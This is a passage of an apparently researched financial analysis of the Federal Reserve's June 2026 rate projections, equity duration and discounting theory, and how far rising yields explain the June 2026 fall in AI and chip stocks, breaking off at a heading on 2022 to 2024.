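Four times a year, the Fed publishes the dot plot, a chart on which each official marks the policy rate they consider appropriate for the end of each of the next few years. The FOMC has 19 participants, 12 of whom vote at any one meeting, but Warsh submitted no projection, so the June chart had 18 dots. Basis Point Insight's *Fed Holds Rates, but Warsh Debut Delivers Hawkish Reset* (2026) listed the dots for the end of 2026. Each figure is the middle of a target range, so 3.625% means no change.

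| Rate at the end of 2026 | Change from June | Officials | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.375% | One cut | 1 | 1 |
| 3.625% | None | 8 | 9 |
| 3.875% | One rise | 3 | 12 |
| 4.125% | Two rises | 5 | 17 |
| 4.375% | Three rises | 1 | 18 |

With 18 dots, the median is the average of the ninth and tenth from the bottom, which were 3.625% and 3.875%. That average is 3.75%, which the Fed published as 3.8% because it rounds to one decimal place. In March the median had been 3.4%, equivalent to one cut, and no official had projected a rise.

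No official chose 3.75%. Nine officials wanted a rise and nine didn't, so Warsh's missing dot would have settled the median. It would have been 3.625% if he had projected no change or a cut, and 3.875% if he had projected one or more rises.

Few people outside the Fed had predicted the result. When the New York Fed (2026) asked roughly 60 market participants to predict the median, at least half answered 3.63%. Tim Cooper (2026) reported in *Fed Review-Jun 2026* that traders quickly priced in a full rise by October, having previously expected one in early 2027. They expected the rate to peak at 4.13%, about half a point above its current level.

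Warsh told reporters that his colleagues' dots were tentative. He added that each dot showed the outcome an official considered most likely, which could still have less than a 50% chance of happening. The median dot fell to 3.6% for the end of 2027 and 3.4% for the end of 2028, which suggests that officials expected any rise to be temporary.

### The case for a rise and the case against

The minutes of the Federal Reserve's June meeting, published on 8 July, set out what officials thought would justify a rise. Most discussed a scenario in which inflation soon started falling toward 2%, and nearly all of those officials thought the Fed could then hold rates or eventually lower them. Most also discussed a scenario in which jobs stayed stable but AI demand, the war or tariffs kept inflation high, and nearly all of those officials said the Fed would then probably have to raise rates. A few already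 saw a case for raising rates in June but agreed to wait.

Those few are hard to reconcile with what Warsh said at his press conference. When a reporter suggested that the Fed's credibility required it to raise rates, or at least threaten to, Warsh replied that none of the 19 people at the table had expressed that judgment.

Christopher Hodge, chief US economist at the investment bank Natixis, gave the main economic argument for leaving rates alone. He told clients after the May jobs report that wage growth had not picked up, productivity was high and people still expected inflation to settle down, as Ma reported. Hodge argued that a labor market can be healthy without adding to inflation, and he described this one as "stable, but not hot."

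The wage figures supported him. Average hourly earnings rose 3.4% in the year to May, half a percentage point less than the year before. Prices rose faster, so workers were losing purchasing power, which is hard to reconcile with a spiral in which wages and prices push each other up. The Dallas Fed's trimmed mean inflation rate, which leaves out the most extreme price changes each month, also fell from 2.6% to 2.4% over the year to May. But the Fed cautioned that this measure had been slow to pick up the surge in inflation in 2021.

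Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, thought inflation might already have peaked in May because gasoline was getting cheaper. It expected the Fed to leave rates unchanged for most of the year, according to Argus' *US inflation accelerates to 3-year high in May* (2026). Optimism about peace and a preliminary agreement between the United States and Iran had also lowered oil futures prices by the time the FOMC met.

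President Trump opposed a rise too. He had spent much of the previous year demanding cuts, and in early June he said the Fed shouldn't raise rates despite higher inflation. He also said he wanted Warsh to make his own decisions. Christopher Rugaber (2026), in *Federal Reserve keeps rate unchanged*, pointed out that a rise could make mortgages and car loans more expensive just before the midterm elections. That gave Trump a political reason to object.

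By contrast, Diane Swonk, chief economist at the accounting firm KPMG, expected two rate rises by the end of the year (KPMG's *Warsh returns to his hawkish roots* (2026)). When Jon Hilsenrath (2026) of Duke University surveyed former Fed officials and staff before the June meeting, they also favored higher rates, putting the appropriate year-end rate at 3.84%, up from 3.60% in March.

Several current officials didn't think the policy rate was holding the economy back at all. Warsh called its effects "uneven," with some restraint visible in housing but hard to see in financial markets. If he was right, waiting was risky, because the existing rate might do little to bring inflation down once the oil shock had passed. Hodge's wage figures were good evidence that inflation wasn't speeding up by itself, but weaker evidence that it would return to 2%, since wage growth had been slowing for a year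 while inflation excluding food and energy rose.

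## Why do higher interest rates lower the value of distant profits?

A rise in interest rates can lower share prices even if companies earn all the profits investors expected. The longer investors must wait for those profits, the more a rise in rates reduces what the profits are worth today. Roytburg used this reasoning to explain why the Nasdaq fell further than the Dow on 5 June. The reasoning is sound, but rates must stay higher for many years to cause large losses, and some AI companies are much more exposed than others.

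### What a future dollar is worth today

If you put $85.73 in an account that pays 8% a year, you will have $100 after two years. At that rate, a promise of $100 in two years is worth $85.73 today, which is its present value. The present value of a payment C is C/(1 + r)^n, where n is the number of years until it arrives and r is the discount rate, the annual return that investors require.

| Payment | Value today at 8% | Value today at 9% | Fall |
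|---|---|---|---|
| $100 in 2 years | $85.73 | $84.17 | 1.8% |
| $100 in 20 years | $21.45 | $17.84 | 16.8% |

The extra percentage point takes about 0.9% off the value for each year of waiting. Over two years that hardly matters, but over 20 years it removes a sixth of the value.

Duration measures this sensitivity. *Robust Asset-Liability Management* (2023) describes it as the percentage change in present value when the interest rate changes by one percentage point, and also as the average time to payment, with larger payments counting for more. The two numbers differ slightly because the percentage change is the average time divided by 1 + r. For $100 due in 20 years at an 8% rate, that gives 20/1.08, or 18.5%. The fall in the table is a little smaller because each further increase in the rate lowers present value by less than the one before.

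### Payments that never end

A bond has a final payment date, but a share doesn't. The simplest way to value one is to assume that the company will pay its shareholders D dollars next year, through dividends or by buying back shares, and that this payment will then grow at a constant rate g forever. The price P is the sum of all the present values:

P = D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)^2 + D(1 + g)^2/(1 + r)^3 + …

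Each term equals the previous one multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r). As long as r is larger than g, the terms keep shrinking and the endless sum has a finite total:

P = D/(r − g)

The derivative of P with respect to r is −D/(r − g)^2. Dividing by P gives −1/(r − g), so the duration is 1/(r − g).

With a discount rate of 8% and growth of 3%, the share costs 20 times next year's payment and has a duration of 20. If the discount rate rises to 9%, the price drops to 16.7 times the payment, a fall of 17%. With growth of 6%, the same rise cuts the price from 50 times the payment to 33.3 times, a fall of 33%. Small changes in the discount rate therefore matter most when shares are expensive relative to their payments. In *stock gyrations*, the economist John Cochrane (2018) applied the formula to a US market that cost 40 times its dividends and found that a half-point rise in real rates would cut prices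 by 16.7%.

An investor who holds on after such a fall earns a better return from then on. If a share drops from $25 to $20 because investors now require 9% a year instead of 8%, its owner will take about 24 years to catch up with the original path.

A rally can make shares more sensitive to interest rates because price and duration both depend on the gap between the discount rate (r) and the growth rate (g). *Valuation Duration of the Stock Market* (2023) measures duration by dividing the market's total value by the price of next year's dividends. If this ratio rises, investors have probably either accepted a lower discount rate or become more optimistic about long-term growth. A rally that only keeps pace with profits doesn't raise the ratio, which is relevant to memory makers because their earnings rose along with their shares.

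### Fast growth that slows down

Growth of 6% forever is unrealistic. US output grows by roughly 4% a year in dollar terms, so a company whose profits grew by 6% would eventually become larger than the whole economy. Assuming 6% growth also makes the price in the example depend heavily on the distant future. At a discount rate of 8%, payments more than 50 years away account for 39% of the price when growth is 6%, but only 9% when it is 3%.

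A more realistic model has a period of fast growth followed by a period of slower growth. The four hypothetical companies below all eventually grow by 4% a year, but they pay shareholders on different schedules.

| Payments to shareholders | Price at 8% | Price at 9% | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 a year for five years, then $1 growing 4% a year | $28.99 | $24.67 | 14.9% |
| $1 next year, growing 4% a year | $25.00 | $20.00 | 20.0% |
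| $1 next year, growing 20% a year until year 10, then 4% | $77.71 | $60.02 | 22.8% |
| Nothing for ten years, then $1 growing 4% a year | $11.58 | $8.45 | 27.0% |

Ten years of rapid growth triple the share's price but add less than three percentage points to its fall when rates rise. The company that pays nothing for a decade loses only about a third more than the steady one, because most of the steady company's value also lies far in the future. A lasting rise in rates should therefore lower share prices across the market, and those of AI companies somewhat more. The Nasdaq's loss on 5 June was three times the Dow's, so discounting alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

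### What goes into the discount rate

The discount rate for a share is the sum of the real interest rate on safe government debt, expected inflation and the equity risk premium, which is the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of that debt. A rate of 8% might consist of 2% for the real rate, 2.5% for inflation and 3.5% for risk. Central banks have the most influence over the real rate, but the other two can change just as much.

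#### Inflation

Higher inflation alone may leave share prices unchanged. Suppose expected inflation rises by two percentage points, lifting the discount rate from 8% to 10%. If the company can raise its prices as fast as everyone else, its profits will also grow two points faster, at 5% instead of 3%. The gap between the discount rate and the growth rate is still five points, so the share is still worth 20 times next year's payment.

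This assumes that the company can pass on its costs and that the central bank doesn't respond by raising real rates. Cochrane agreed that inflation should make little difference to shares unless real rates move too. The rise in real yields by June 2026 was therefore more dangerous for shares than the earlier rise in two-year yields, which came largely from expected inflation.

#### Economic growth

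Real rates also tend to rise when people expect the economy to grow faster, because companies want to borrow more to invest and people who expect to be richer have less reason to save. If the real rate and profit growth both rise by one percentage point, the gap between r and g doesn't change, and neither does the price.

Whether faster growth raises or lowers share prices depends on how much it raises real interest rates. Cochrane estimated that real rates rise by between half a point and two points for each extra point of growth. For a share with a discount rate of 8% and growth of 3%, an extra point of growth would raise the price by 11% if real rates rose by half a point, but lower it by 17% if they rose by two points. Good news about the economy can therefore lower share prices even if the Fed does nothing. Cochrane thought this a plausible explanation for the market's fall in February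 2018.

Strong economic news may be less favorable for AI companies than for the average company. A strong jobs report is a sign of more business for banks, shops and builders, but it is little guide to how many chips Microsoft will buy in 2030. AI shares may therefore be subject to the higher discount rate without getting much of the extra growth.

Nissim and Penman's study of company accounts, *The Association between Changes in Interest Rates, Earnings, and Equity Values*, found that companies tend to earn more after interest rates rise, but typically not enough to make up for the higher return that investors require.

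In *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations*, Gormsen and Lazarus (2025) identified three reasons real rates change. People may expect different growth, feel more or less uncertain, or want a different reward for waiting, which the economists call pure discounting. An inflow of foreign savings, for example, can lower interest rates without any change in growth or risk. Only pure discounting affects shares as strongly as the basic formula predicts. When rates fall because people are more worried about the future, the risk premium usually rises and cancels some or all of the benefit.

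By their estimate, pure discounting caused about 35% of the decline in long-term US real rates since 1990. Federal Reserve economist Michael Smolyansky gave interest rates a much bigger role in *End of an era* (2023), concluding that falling risk-free rates explained the entire increase in US price-to-earnings ratios from 1989 to 2019.

International evidence favors Gormsen and Lazarus. Across the G7 economies since 1990, there was almost no relationship between how far interest rates fell and how much share valuations rose. If lower rates always raised valuations one for one, valuations should have risen most where rates fell furthest. Pure discounting explained about 80% of the differences between countries. But seven countries are a small sample, and pure discounting is whatever remains after subtracting estimates of growth and uncertainty, so it includes any errors in those estimates.

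*Duration-Based Stock Valuation* (van Binsbergen, 2020) found, using data from several countries, that government bonds with the same duration as the stock market had performed at least as well as shares over half a century. This is surprising because shareholders are supposed to earn extra for taking risk. Gormsen and Lazarus explain this by arguing that much of the fall in interest rates came from weaker growth and greater uncertainty, which helped bonds but not shares.

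#### The equity risk premium

Nobody can observe the risk premium directly, and estimates from the spring of 2026 differed widely. The *Weekly Market Commentary* (2026) published on 1 June by LPL Research, part of the brokerage firm LPL, divided the S&P 500's expected profits by its price and subtracted the ten-year Treasury yield. The result was 0.2 percentage points, compared with a long-term average of 2.5. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, put the premium at 4.36% at the start of May, according to Deep Store's *IMPLIED_ERP*, which republishes his series.

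LPL used a single year of profits, so its figure leaves out any later growth, which ordinary Treasury bonds don't offer because their interest is fixed. Damodaran included growth by finding the discount rate at which expected dividends and buybacks add up to the current price of the index. His 4.36% is therefore the better estimate of the extra return shareholders expected over bonds, and LPL was too gloomy in suggesting that they could expect none.

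Still, both measures were low compared with their own histories. Damodaran's had been lower only about 15% of the time since 2008, and the index company MSCI (2026) found that its measure had fallen to a level last seen in the dot-com era.

A low premium makes shares more sensitive because it narrows the gap between r and g. The premium can also rise quickly. In *Markets Reprice Risk in Real Time*, Damodaran gives the example of a crisis that raises the premium from 4% to 6%. That would cut the price of the steady company in the table by one third, from $25 to $16.67, even if the Fed's rate didn't change.

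### Why one Fed move changes little

Suppose the Fed raises its rate by a quarter of a point and investors expect it to reverse the move after two years. The discount rate is then 8.25% for two years and 8% after that. A $100 payment due in 20 years falls in value from $21.45 to $21.36, and one due in 40 years falls from $4.60 to $4.58. Every payment due after the second year loses about 0.5%, because the higher rate applies for only two years. Payments that arrive sooner lose less, so no share should fall by more than about 0.5%.

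The same is true of larger moves if they are temporary. If discount rates rose for two years by 0.8 percentage points, about as much as the expected policy rate for December had risen since the war began, distant profits would lose about 1.5% of their value. But a permanent rise of only a quarter of a percentage point would cut the price of the steady company by 5.9%.

Predictions that the Fed will sharply lower AI share prices by making distant profits less valuable therefore depend on a further assumption. Investors might treat a small rise as the first of many, or conclude that real rates will stay higher for decades. They might also become more nervous and demand a larger risk premium. A rise could also reduce the profits themselves by slowing the economy, but that argument is separate from discounting.

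Economists disagree about how much the Fed influences long-term rates. Cochrane argued that the Fed's short-term rate has only a weak connection to the yields on bonds of ten years or more, which matter most for shares, and that the Fed can't move real rates for long. Gormsen and Lazarus studied surprise announcements by central banks and found that most of the resulting change in long-term yields came from pure discounting, the kind of change that hurts shares most. Both findings can be right, because a surprise can move long-term yields on the day without determining their level years later. Either way, long-term real yields are a better guide to the danger for AI shares than the number of rate rises that traders expect.

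### How researchers measure a share's duration

A bond's payments and their dates are set in advance, but shareholders have to estimate how much they will receive and when. Dechow, Sloan and Soliman (2004), in *Implied Equity Duration*, developed a method for doing this that needs only a company's accounts and its market value.

1. They forecast ten years of payments to shareholders. A company can pay out whatever profit it doesn't keep to expand, so the forecast requires its return on equity (profit divided by the shareholders' capital) and the growth of that capital.
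2. They assume that unusual companies gradually become ordinary. Each year, 57% of the gap between a company's return on equity and the 12% average remains, and only 24% of the gap between its growth and the 6% average.
3. They discount the forecast payments at 12% and subtract the total from the company's market value. Whatever is left must come from payments after year ten, which they treat as a constant annual amount that continues forever. The average wait for that money is 19.3 years.
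4. They average the waiting times for the two periods, weighting each by its share of the company's value.

The paper's two examples from 1999 were Alaska Air and Amazon. Alaska Air was solidly profitable. The payments forecast for its first ten years were worth 64% of its market value, and its duration was 10.0 years. Amazon was losing money and growing fast, and in the model it needed more money from shareholders until year eight. Its first ten years were worth minus 21% of its market value, so later payments had to account for 121%, and its duration was 23.0 years. A rise in the discount rate from 12% to 13% would cut Amazon's price by roughly 21% and Alaska Air's by roughly 9%.

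Across 126,870 annual observations of US companies from 1961 to 1999, the average duration was 15.1 years, and half of the results fell between 13.3 and 17.4. The method probably makes companies look more alike than they are, since it assumes they all become ordinary within about ten years. The forecasts can also be badly wrong. The forecast for Amazon's 2009 earnings was about $69 million, but the company earned $902 million. Dechow and colleagues acknowledged that their forecasts were crude but argued that they were good enough to rank companies.

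Michael Weber used essentially the same method in a 2018 study of duration and share returns. In *A New Measure of Equity Duration*, Schröder and Esterer replaced the formula for the first years with analysts' forecasts of each company's cash flow, which can include news missing from last year's accounts.

The pandemic shutdowns of early 2020 mostly destroyed near-term profits, so companies with distant profits should have lost less value. Dechow, Erhard and colleagues (2021) found in *Implied Equity Duration* that they did, which suggests that implied equity duration captures when companies earn their money.

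Duration is a less reliable guide to how stocks react to rising interest rates than to how bonds do. *Is there an Equity Duration Premium* (2022) points out that researchers use the word to mean both the timing of payments and the sensitivity to discount rates. For a bond with fixed payments the two go together, but a company's expected profits can change on the same day as interest rates. When Gormsen and Lazarus sorted companies by predicted duration, the long-duration group did not react more strongly to ordinary changes in interest rates, only to changes in pure discounting.

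Long-duration shares have also tended to earn lower returns. Dechow and colleagues offered two explanations. Investors with long horizons may accept lower returns on such shares, or investors may be too optimistic about glamorous companies and end up disappointed. If the second explanation is right, AI shares could do badly even if interest rates don't change.

### Which AI companies have distant profits?

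Investors in Nvidia don't have to wait ten years for profits. In the three months to 25 October 2026, the company earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. The danger for Nvidia is that its customers will buy fewer chips. It would then resemble the first company in the table of payments, whose best years come early and whose price is the least sensitive to interest rates.

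The chip sector as a whole looks similar. Dechow and colleagues offer a shortcut for estimating duration from the price-to-earnings ratio. It assumes that a company pays out all its profits and that those profits stay the same for ten years. In May, chip companies traded at about 25 times expected earnings, which gives a duration of 16.0 years. The S&P 500 traded at about 21 times, which gives 15.4 years. The shortcut is rough, and it was off by seven years for Alaska Air. But the two results are so close that it is hard to call chipmakers unusually long-duration stocks based on their earnings.

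Hyperscalers are harder to classify. They also make large profits, which is why Krishna of Barclays expected them to withstand higher rates. But duration depends on the cash that shareholders can receive, and these companies were spending much of their cash on data centers. A company that earns $100 billion a year can pay out $70 billion now if it keeps $30 billion to expand, but only $10 billion if it keeps $90 billion. In the second case, its shareholders have to wait for the new data centers to pay off. The AI boom has therefore probably lengthened the duration of hyperscalers' shares. The companies can shorten it again by building less, an option that a company without profits doesn't have.

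The argument about distant profits applies best to the companies that develop AI models. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, 14 times as much as a year earlier (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). It also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Franzen cautioned that this loss needed closer examination, and accounting losses can include charges that use no cash. Investors expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion (The Irish Times, 2026, *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing*), roughly 46 to 54 times annual sales at the pace of the first half.

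Suppose that Anthropic pays its shareholders nothing for ten years and that its payments then grow by 4% a year. At a discount rate of 8%, the company is worth $1.5 trillion only if its first payment, in year 11, is about $130 billion, half of what Nvidia was earning annually in the autumn of 2026. If the discount rate rises to 9%, the same payments are worth only $1.09 trillion. Investors may well demand an even higher return from such a young company. At 12%, the first payment would have to be about $373 billion to justify the $1.5 trillion price.

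SpaceX had about $75 billion in future revenue from contracts to rent out computing power. Even if all of that were profit, it would cover only about 4% of the planned $1.75 trillion valuation. Because so much of the valuation depends on later years, careful analysts can reach very different estimates. The research firm Morningstar valued the company at less than half the planned price, Roytburg reported.

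But neither SpaceX nor Anthropic had sold shares to the public by 5 June. The shares that fell most that day included those of Micron and other chipmakers with large current profits. Shares in such companies should be less sensitive to interest rates than shares in companies that have yet to make a profit.

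## How much of the June fall can interest rates explain?

Interest rates probably caused between a sixth and a quarter of the chip index's 10.3% fall on 5 June 2026, and around half of the S&P 500's 2.6% fall. These rough estimates come from comparing that day with 17 June, when a Fed meeting pushed yields up by a similar amount but chip stocks finished higher. A calculation based on duration attributes an even smaller share to interest rates.

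### The duration test

A share's price falls by roughly its duration multiplied by the rise in its discount rate. Ma reported that the ten-year Treasury yield rose 5.5 basis points (0.055 percentage points) on 5 June. A steady company with a duration of 20 should therefore have lost about 1.1%. A company with a duration of 50, whose payments investors expect to grow by 6% a year forever, should have lost about 2.7%.

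The rise in yields would explain the whole of the S&P 500's fall only if the index had a duration of about 48. The SOX would need a duration of about 187, which under the constant-growth formula means a price of 187 times next year's payment to shareholders. The shortcut of Dechow and colleagues gave chipmakers a duration of only 16, so the rise in yields would have lowered their share prices by 0.9%.

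Even these small losses may be overestimates, because the calculation assumes that interest rates rose permanently. If rates beyond the tenth year stayed the same, no payment lost more than about 0.5% of its value.

The test can also understate the effect of rates. The ten-year yield includes expected inflation, which may have fallen that day because oil got cheaper. In that case the real yield, which matters more for shares, rose by more than 5.5 basis points. Even a rise twice that size would explain only about a fifth of the SOX's loss, assuming a duration of 20.

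A bigger problem is that the discount rate for a share includes the equity risk premium, which can jump on the same morning as bond yields. For a share with a duration of 20, a rise of half a percentage point in the premium would have turned a 1.1% loss into a 10.3% loss. If the jobs report made investors more nervous about owning expensive shares, interest rates did more harm than the arithmetic shows, but Broadcom's forecast could also have made them nervous.

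### Other reasons to sell

Muhammad Qubbaj, who helps run Goldman Sachs' US interest rate products business, discussed the sell-off in the bank's podcast *The Outlook for AI-Related Stocks and US Interest Rates* (2026), recorded on 11 June. "I want to be careful with the causation there," he said. He agreed that shares lose some support when rates rise, but he also pointed to the conflict in the Middle East, the speed of the rally and investors' large positions. He didn't say how much each had contributed. He expected the AI rally to continue.

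The Middle East is the least convincing of these explanations for the fall in stocks on 5 June itself. Hopes of a peace deal were fading, but oil fell about 2% that day. It should have risen if traders had suddenly become more worried about the Strait of Hormuz.

Broadcom's forecast is a more likely cause than interest rates. On Thursday the SOX lost 2.15%, according to TheStreet Pro, while yields fell. The selling resumed before Friday's jobs report. Reuters' *Nasdaq, S&P futures decline as semiconductors slip; payrolls in focus* (2026) reported that Nvidia was down 1.2% in early trading, and that Intel, Micron, AMD and Broadcom had lost between 1.2% and 2.5%.

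These early losses were much smaller than the final ones, so something made the selling worse after 8:30 a.m., when the Labor Department published the jobs report. The brokerage E*TRADE (2026) described the jobs figures as an accelerant for a fall that chip stocks had started. But they can't easily explain why the selling went on for so long. The SOX was down 5.8% by 11:25 a.m., according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026), and lost almost another 5% before the close. The S&P 500 had lost only about 72 points by 11:25 a.m., out of the 201 it would lose that day.

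Bond traders usually react to a jobs report within minutes. Stock investors may take longer to work out what it means, but several hours of falling prices look more like people selling because others are selling. Leveraged funds, which have to sell after a fall, would have added to the selling, and so would the afternoon report that Meta might issue new shares. Alphabet had announced an $84.75 billion share sale that week.

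Investors may also have lowered their estimates of future AI profits. If they had decided that chipmakers would earn 10% less in every future year, chip shares would have fallen 10% without any change in interest rates. But the SOX rose 5.6% on Monday and recovered about half of Friday's loss, which is hard to reconcile with such a lasting cut in expected profits. Some companies did have good news that day. Intel gained 11% on a report that Alphabet and Nvidia might use it as a backup chip supplier.

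Monday's rebound also counts against the interest rate explanation. If higher yields had caused Friday's loss, chip stocks shouldn't have recovered until yields fell again, but they recovered without that fall. The rebound fits better with the view of Ohsung Kwon at Wells Fargo, who blamed crowded positions and told Reuters he didn't think the bull market in chip stocks was over, as The Straits Times reported.

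### Which shares fell, and which rose

Other sectors help to separate the causes. Utilities and property companies are usually among the shares most sensitive to interest rates, because they borrow heavily and investors often hold them for their dividends, as an alternative to bonds. On 5 June, utilities rose 0.8% and real estate 0.7%, according to that evening's *Stock Market Update*. Makers of food and household goods gained 1.6%. On Monday, when chip stocks recovered and the two-year yield didn't move, utilities fell 1.9% and real estate 1.6%.

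This looks like investors moving money out of AI shares into duller companies on Friday and moving some of it back on Monday. If fear of higher rates had driven most of the selling, utilities and real estate should have fallen on Friday too.

The fall in small companies' shares supports the interest rate explanation. The Russell 2000, an index of small US companies, fell 3.5% on 5 June, and such companies tend to rely more on bank loans and other debt whose cost rises quickly with the policy rate. The S&P 500 would have fallen 1.5% if every company had counted equally, so the losses extended beyond the technology giants.

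Chip stocks and bond yields moved as follows on five eventful days in June. The yields come from Briefing.com's closing reports for 4, 5, 8, 17 and 23 June and can differ by a few basis points from other news services' figures.

| Day | SOX | S&P 500 | Two-year yield | Ten-year yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | −2.2% | +0.4% | −4 basis points | −1 basis point |
| 5 June | −10.3% | −2.6% | +11 | +6 |
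| 8 June | +5.6% | +0.3% | 0 | +2 |
| 17 June | +1.4% | −1.2% | +11 | +4 |
| 23 June | −7.9% | −1.4% | −4 | −2 |

Of the five days, 5 June was the only one on which chip stocks fell while yields rose. The days were chosen because they were eventful, so they can't establish how chip stocks usually respond to yields, but they do show that the SOX could move by 5% or more without a change in bond yields that would explain it.

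The fall of 23 June also shows how readily people blamed interest rates. Newsday (2026) attributed it to worries that rates might rise by the end of the year, yet both yields fell that day and real estate gained 1.4%. The fall had started in South Korea, where the Kospi lost nearly 10% and the country's top financial regulator expressed regret over allowing leveraged funds tied to Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix. Investors can worry about rates on a day when yields fall, but if those worries had grown much that day, the two-year yield should have risen.

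### The Fed meeting of 17 June

The Fed's June decision allows a cleaner test, because most of the important news that afternoon was about interest rates. Choe (2026) reported that traders raised the odds of a rate rise in 2026 from 59.5% to 84% after half of the officials' projections showed one by December. The change was about as large as on 5 June, when the odds of a higher rate after the December meeting rose from around 50% to 71%.

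If AI shares were the most sensitive to interest rates, they should have fallen the most when stocks dropped on bets that the Fed would raise rates in 2026. The S&P 500 lost 1.21% to close at 7,420.10, the Dow lost 0.98% and the Nasdaq Composite lost 1.34%, according to Carew and Shankar (2026), in *US STOCKS-Wall Street sinks on bets Fed will hike rates this year*. The Nasdaq 100 fell 0.99%. The SOX, an index of semiconductor stocks, rose 1.38%, which DeFotis (2026), in *Closing Bell*, took as a sign that the AI trade was resilient.

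Chip stocks were less resilient than their closing figures suggest, because they had risen strongly before the Fed's announcement. This was partly because investors were buying after sharp losses on Tuesday. Intel had also reported progress with a new manufacturing process, and Citi had raised its price targets for three makers of chip equipment. The *Stock Market Update* for 1:05 p.m., 55 minutes before the announcement, makes it possible to separate the morning's trading from the afternoon's.

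| Index | By 1:05 p.m. | At the close | Change in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOX | +3.2% | +1.4% | −1.8% |
| Dow Jones | +0.4% | −1.0% | −1.3% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.1% | −1.3% | −1.2% |
| S&P 500 | −0.1% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

After the Fed's decision, chip stocks fell about one and a half times as much as the market, compared with almost four times as much as the S&P 500 on 5 June. The Dow, which has less technology in it, lost slightly more than the Nasdaq on the afternoon of the decision. On 5 June the Nasdaq had done worse than the Dow, and Roytburg used that gap to illustrate how rates hurt distant profits.

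The Fed caused only a minority of the hyperscalers' losses that day. Meta fell 5.4%, Microsoft 3.8% and Amazon 3.5%, and about two thirds or more of each loss came by 1:05 p.m. Industries that depend on their customers' borrowing did worse than chipmakers over the whole day. Real estate companies fell 2.5%, a fund of homebuilders and related companies fell 2.3%, and Carvana, which sells used cars, fell 10.3%.

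The afternoon of 17 June also provides a rough estimate of how much interest rates contributed to the fall in stocks on 5 June. The two-year yield rose 11 basis points on both days. If that rise had the same effect on stocks each time, rates explain about 1.1 points of the S&P 500's 2.6% fall on 5 June and about 1.8 points of the 10.3% fall in the SOX chip index. The ten-year yield rose about one and a half times as much on 5 June as on 17 June, so scaling by that yield instead raises the estimates to about 1.7 points for the S&P 500 and 2.6 points for the SOX. Even the higher estimate leaves about three quarters of the SOX's fall to other causes.

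This estimate could be too high or too low because the two days differed. Some of the rise in yields on 17 June came before the Fed's announcement, after strong figures for retail sales and pending home sales (Barchart, 2026), so the decision itself may have pushed stocks down with a smaller rise in yields than the full day's figure. Investors had also just been through a crash, and those most likely to panic may already have sold. On 5 June, a modest shock from the bond market hit a sector that many people had bought with borrowed money or through leveraged funds. Interest rates might have triggered a much larger fall that day, even if they would have done little harm in a calmer market.

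By 10:05 the next morning the SOX was up another 4.9%, according to the *Stock Market Update*, although the Fed's projections hadn't changed overnight. Intel led the gains after President Trump said it would make chips for Apple.

### What past Fed surprises did to shares

The economists Ben Bernanke and Kenneth Kuttner published the standard study of this question, *What Explains the Stock Market's Reaction to Federal Reserve Policy?*, in 2005, the year before Bernanke became Fed chair. They used federal funds futures to isolate the part of each rate change that investors had not already priced in. If futures implied a cut of 25 basis points and the Fed cut by 50, the surprise was 25 basis points.

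They applied this method to Fed decisions between 1989 and 2002 and compared each surprise with that day's change in share prices. An unexpected cut of 25 basis points raised the broad US market by about 1% on average, and an unexpected rise of the same size lowered it by about as much. Technology and telecommunications shares moved about 1.5 times as much as the market. The ratio of the SOX's move to the S&P 500's on the afternoon of 17 June was similar.

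On 5 June, the policy rate that futures implied for December 2026 rose by only about 10 basis points. By Bernanke and Kuttner's 2005 estimates, such a surprise would lower the market by about 0.4% and technology shares by about 0.6%. The comparison isn't exact, because they studied surprise changes in the current rate, whereas the jobs report changed the rate traders expected six months later. Rate surprises also explained less than a fifth of the variation in share prices on the Fed days they studied.

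Bernanke and Kuttner then used a statistical model to divide the shares' reaction into changes in expected real interest rates, expected dividends and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares. Real interest rates accounted for only a small part. The largest part came from the extra return, which suggests that a surprise rate rise mainly makes investors less willing to take risks. This supports the main objection to the duration test, since the ten-year Treasury yield doesn't include that extra return. It also means the Fed could hurt AI shares without pushing long-term yields up much.

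Later studies found that a Fed decision can also change what people think about the economy. In *High-Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality* (2018), Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson measured how interest rates changed in the half hour around Fed announcements. After a surprise increase, professional forecasters tended to raise their growth forecasts. Higher rates would be expected to slow the economy, so Nakamura and Steinsson concluded that people took the increase as a sign that the Fed had seen good news.

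Marek Jarociński and Peter Karadi (2020) used share prices to tell the two effects apart in *Deconstructing Monetary Policy Surprises*. If rates rise and shares fall after an announcement, investors have probably learned that policy will be tighter, but if both rise, they have probably learned that the economy is stronger. Michael Bauer and Eric Swanson (2023) argued instead, in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"*, that the Fed and the forecasters were often responding to the same public news, such as a strong jobs report, and that investors had underestimated how much the Fed would respond to it.

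By Jarociński and Karadi's rule, 17 June was an ordinary case of tighter policy. The Fed also gave investors little reason for optimism about the economy, since it lowered its 2026 growth forecast from 2.4% to 2.2% and raised its forecast for inflation excluding food and energy from 2.7% to 3.3%. The 5 June jobs report contained good news about growth, which should have offset some of the harm from higher yields, but shares still fell much further.

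Good news about jobs often hurts share prices. In *The Stock Market's Reaction to Unemployment News* (2005), John Boyd, Jian Hu and Ravi Jagannathan studied more than four decades of unemployment reports and found that share prices usually rose on news of higher unemployment when the economy was growing, and fell on such news when it was shrinking. In a growing economy, the prospect of lower interest rates outweighed the prospect of weaker profits. It was therefore normal for the market to fall on 5 June after a strong jobs report in an expansion. The size of the fall in chip stocks is much harder to explain this way.

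None of these studies covers the AI rally, and chip companies in 2026 may behave differently from the technology companies of the 1990s. But Gormsen and Lazarus found that long-duration shares do not react more strongly than other shares to ordinary changes in interest rates, which is another reason to doubt that AI shares always fall the most.

### Technology shares and interest rates from 2022 to 2024

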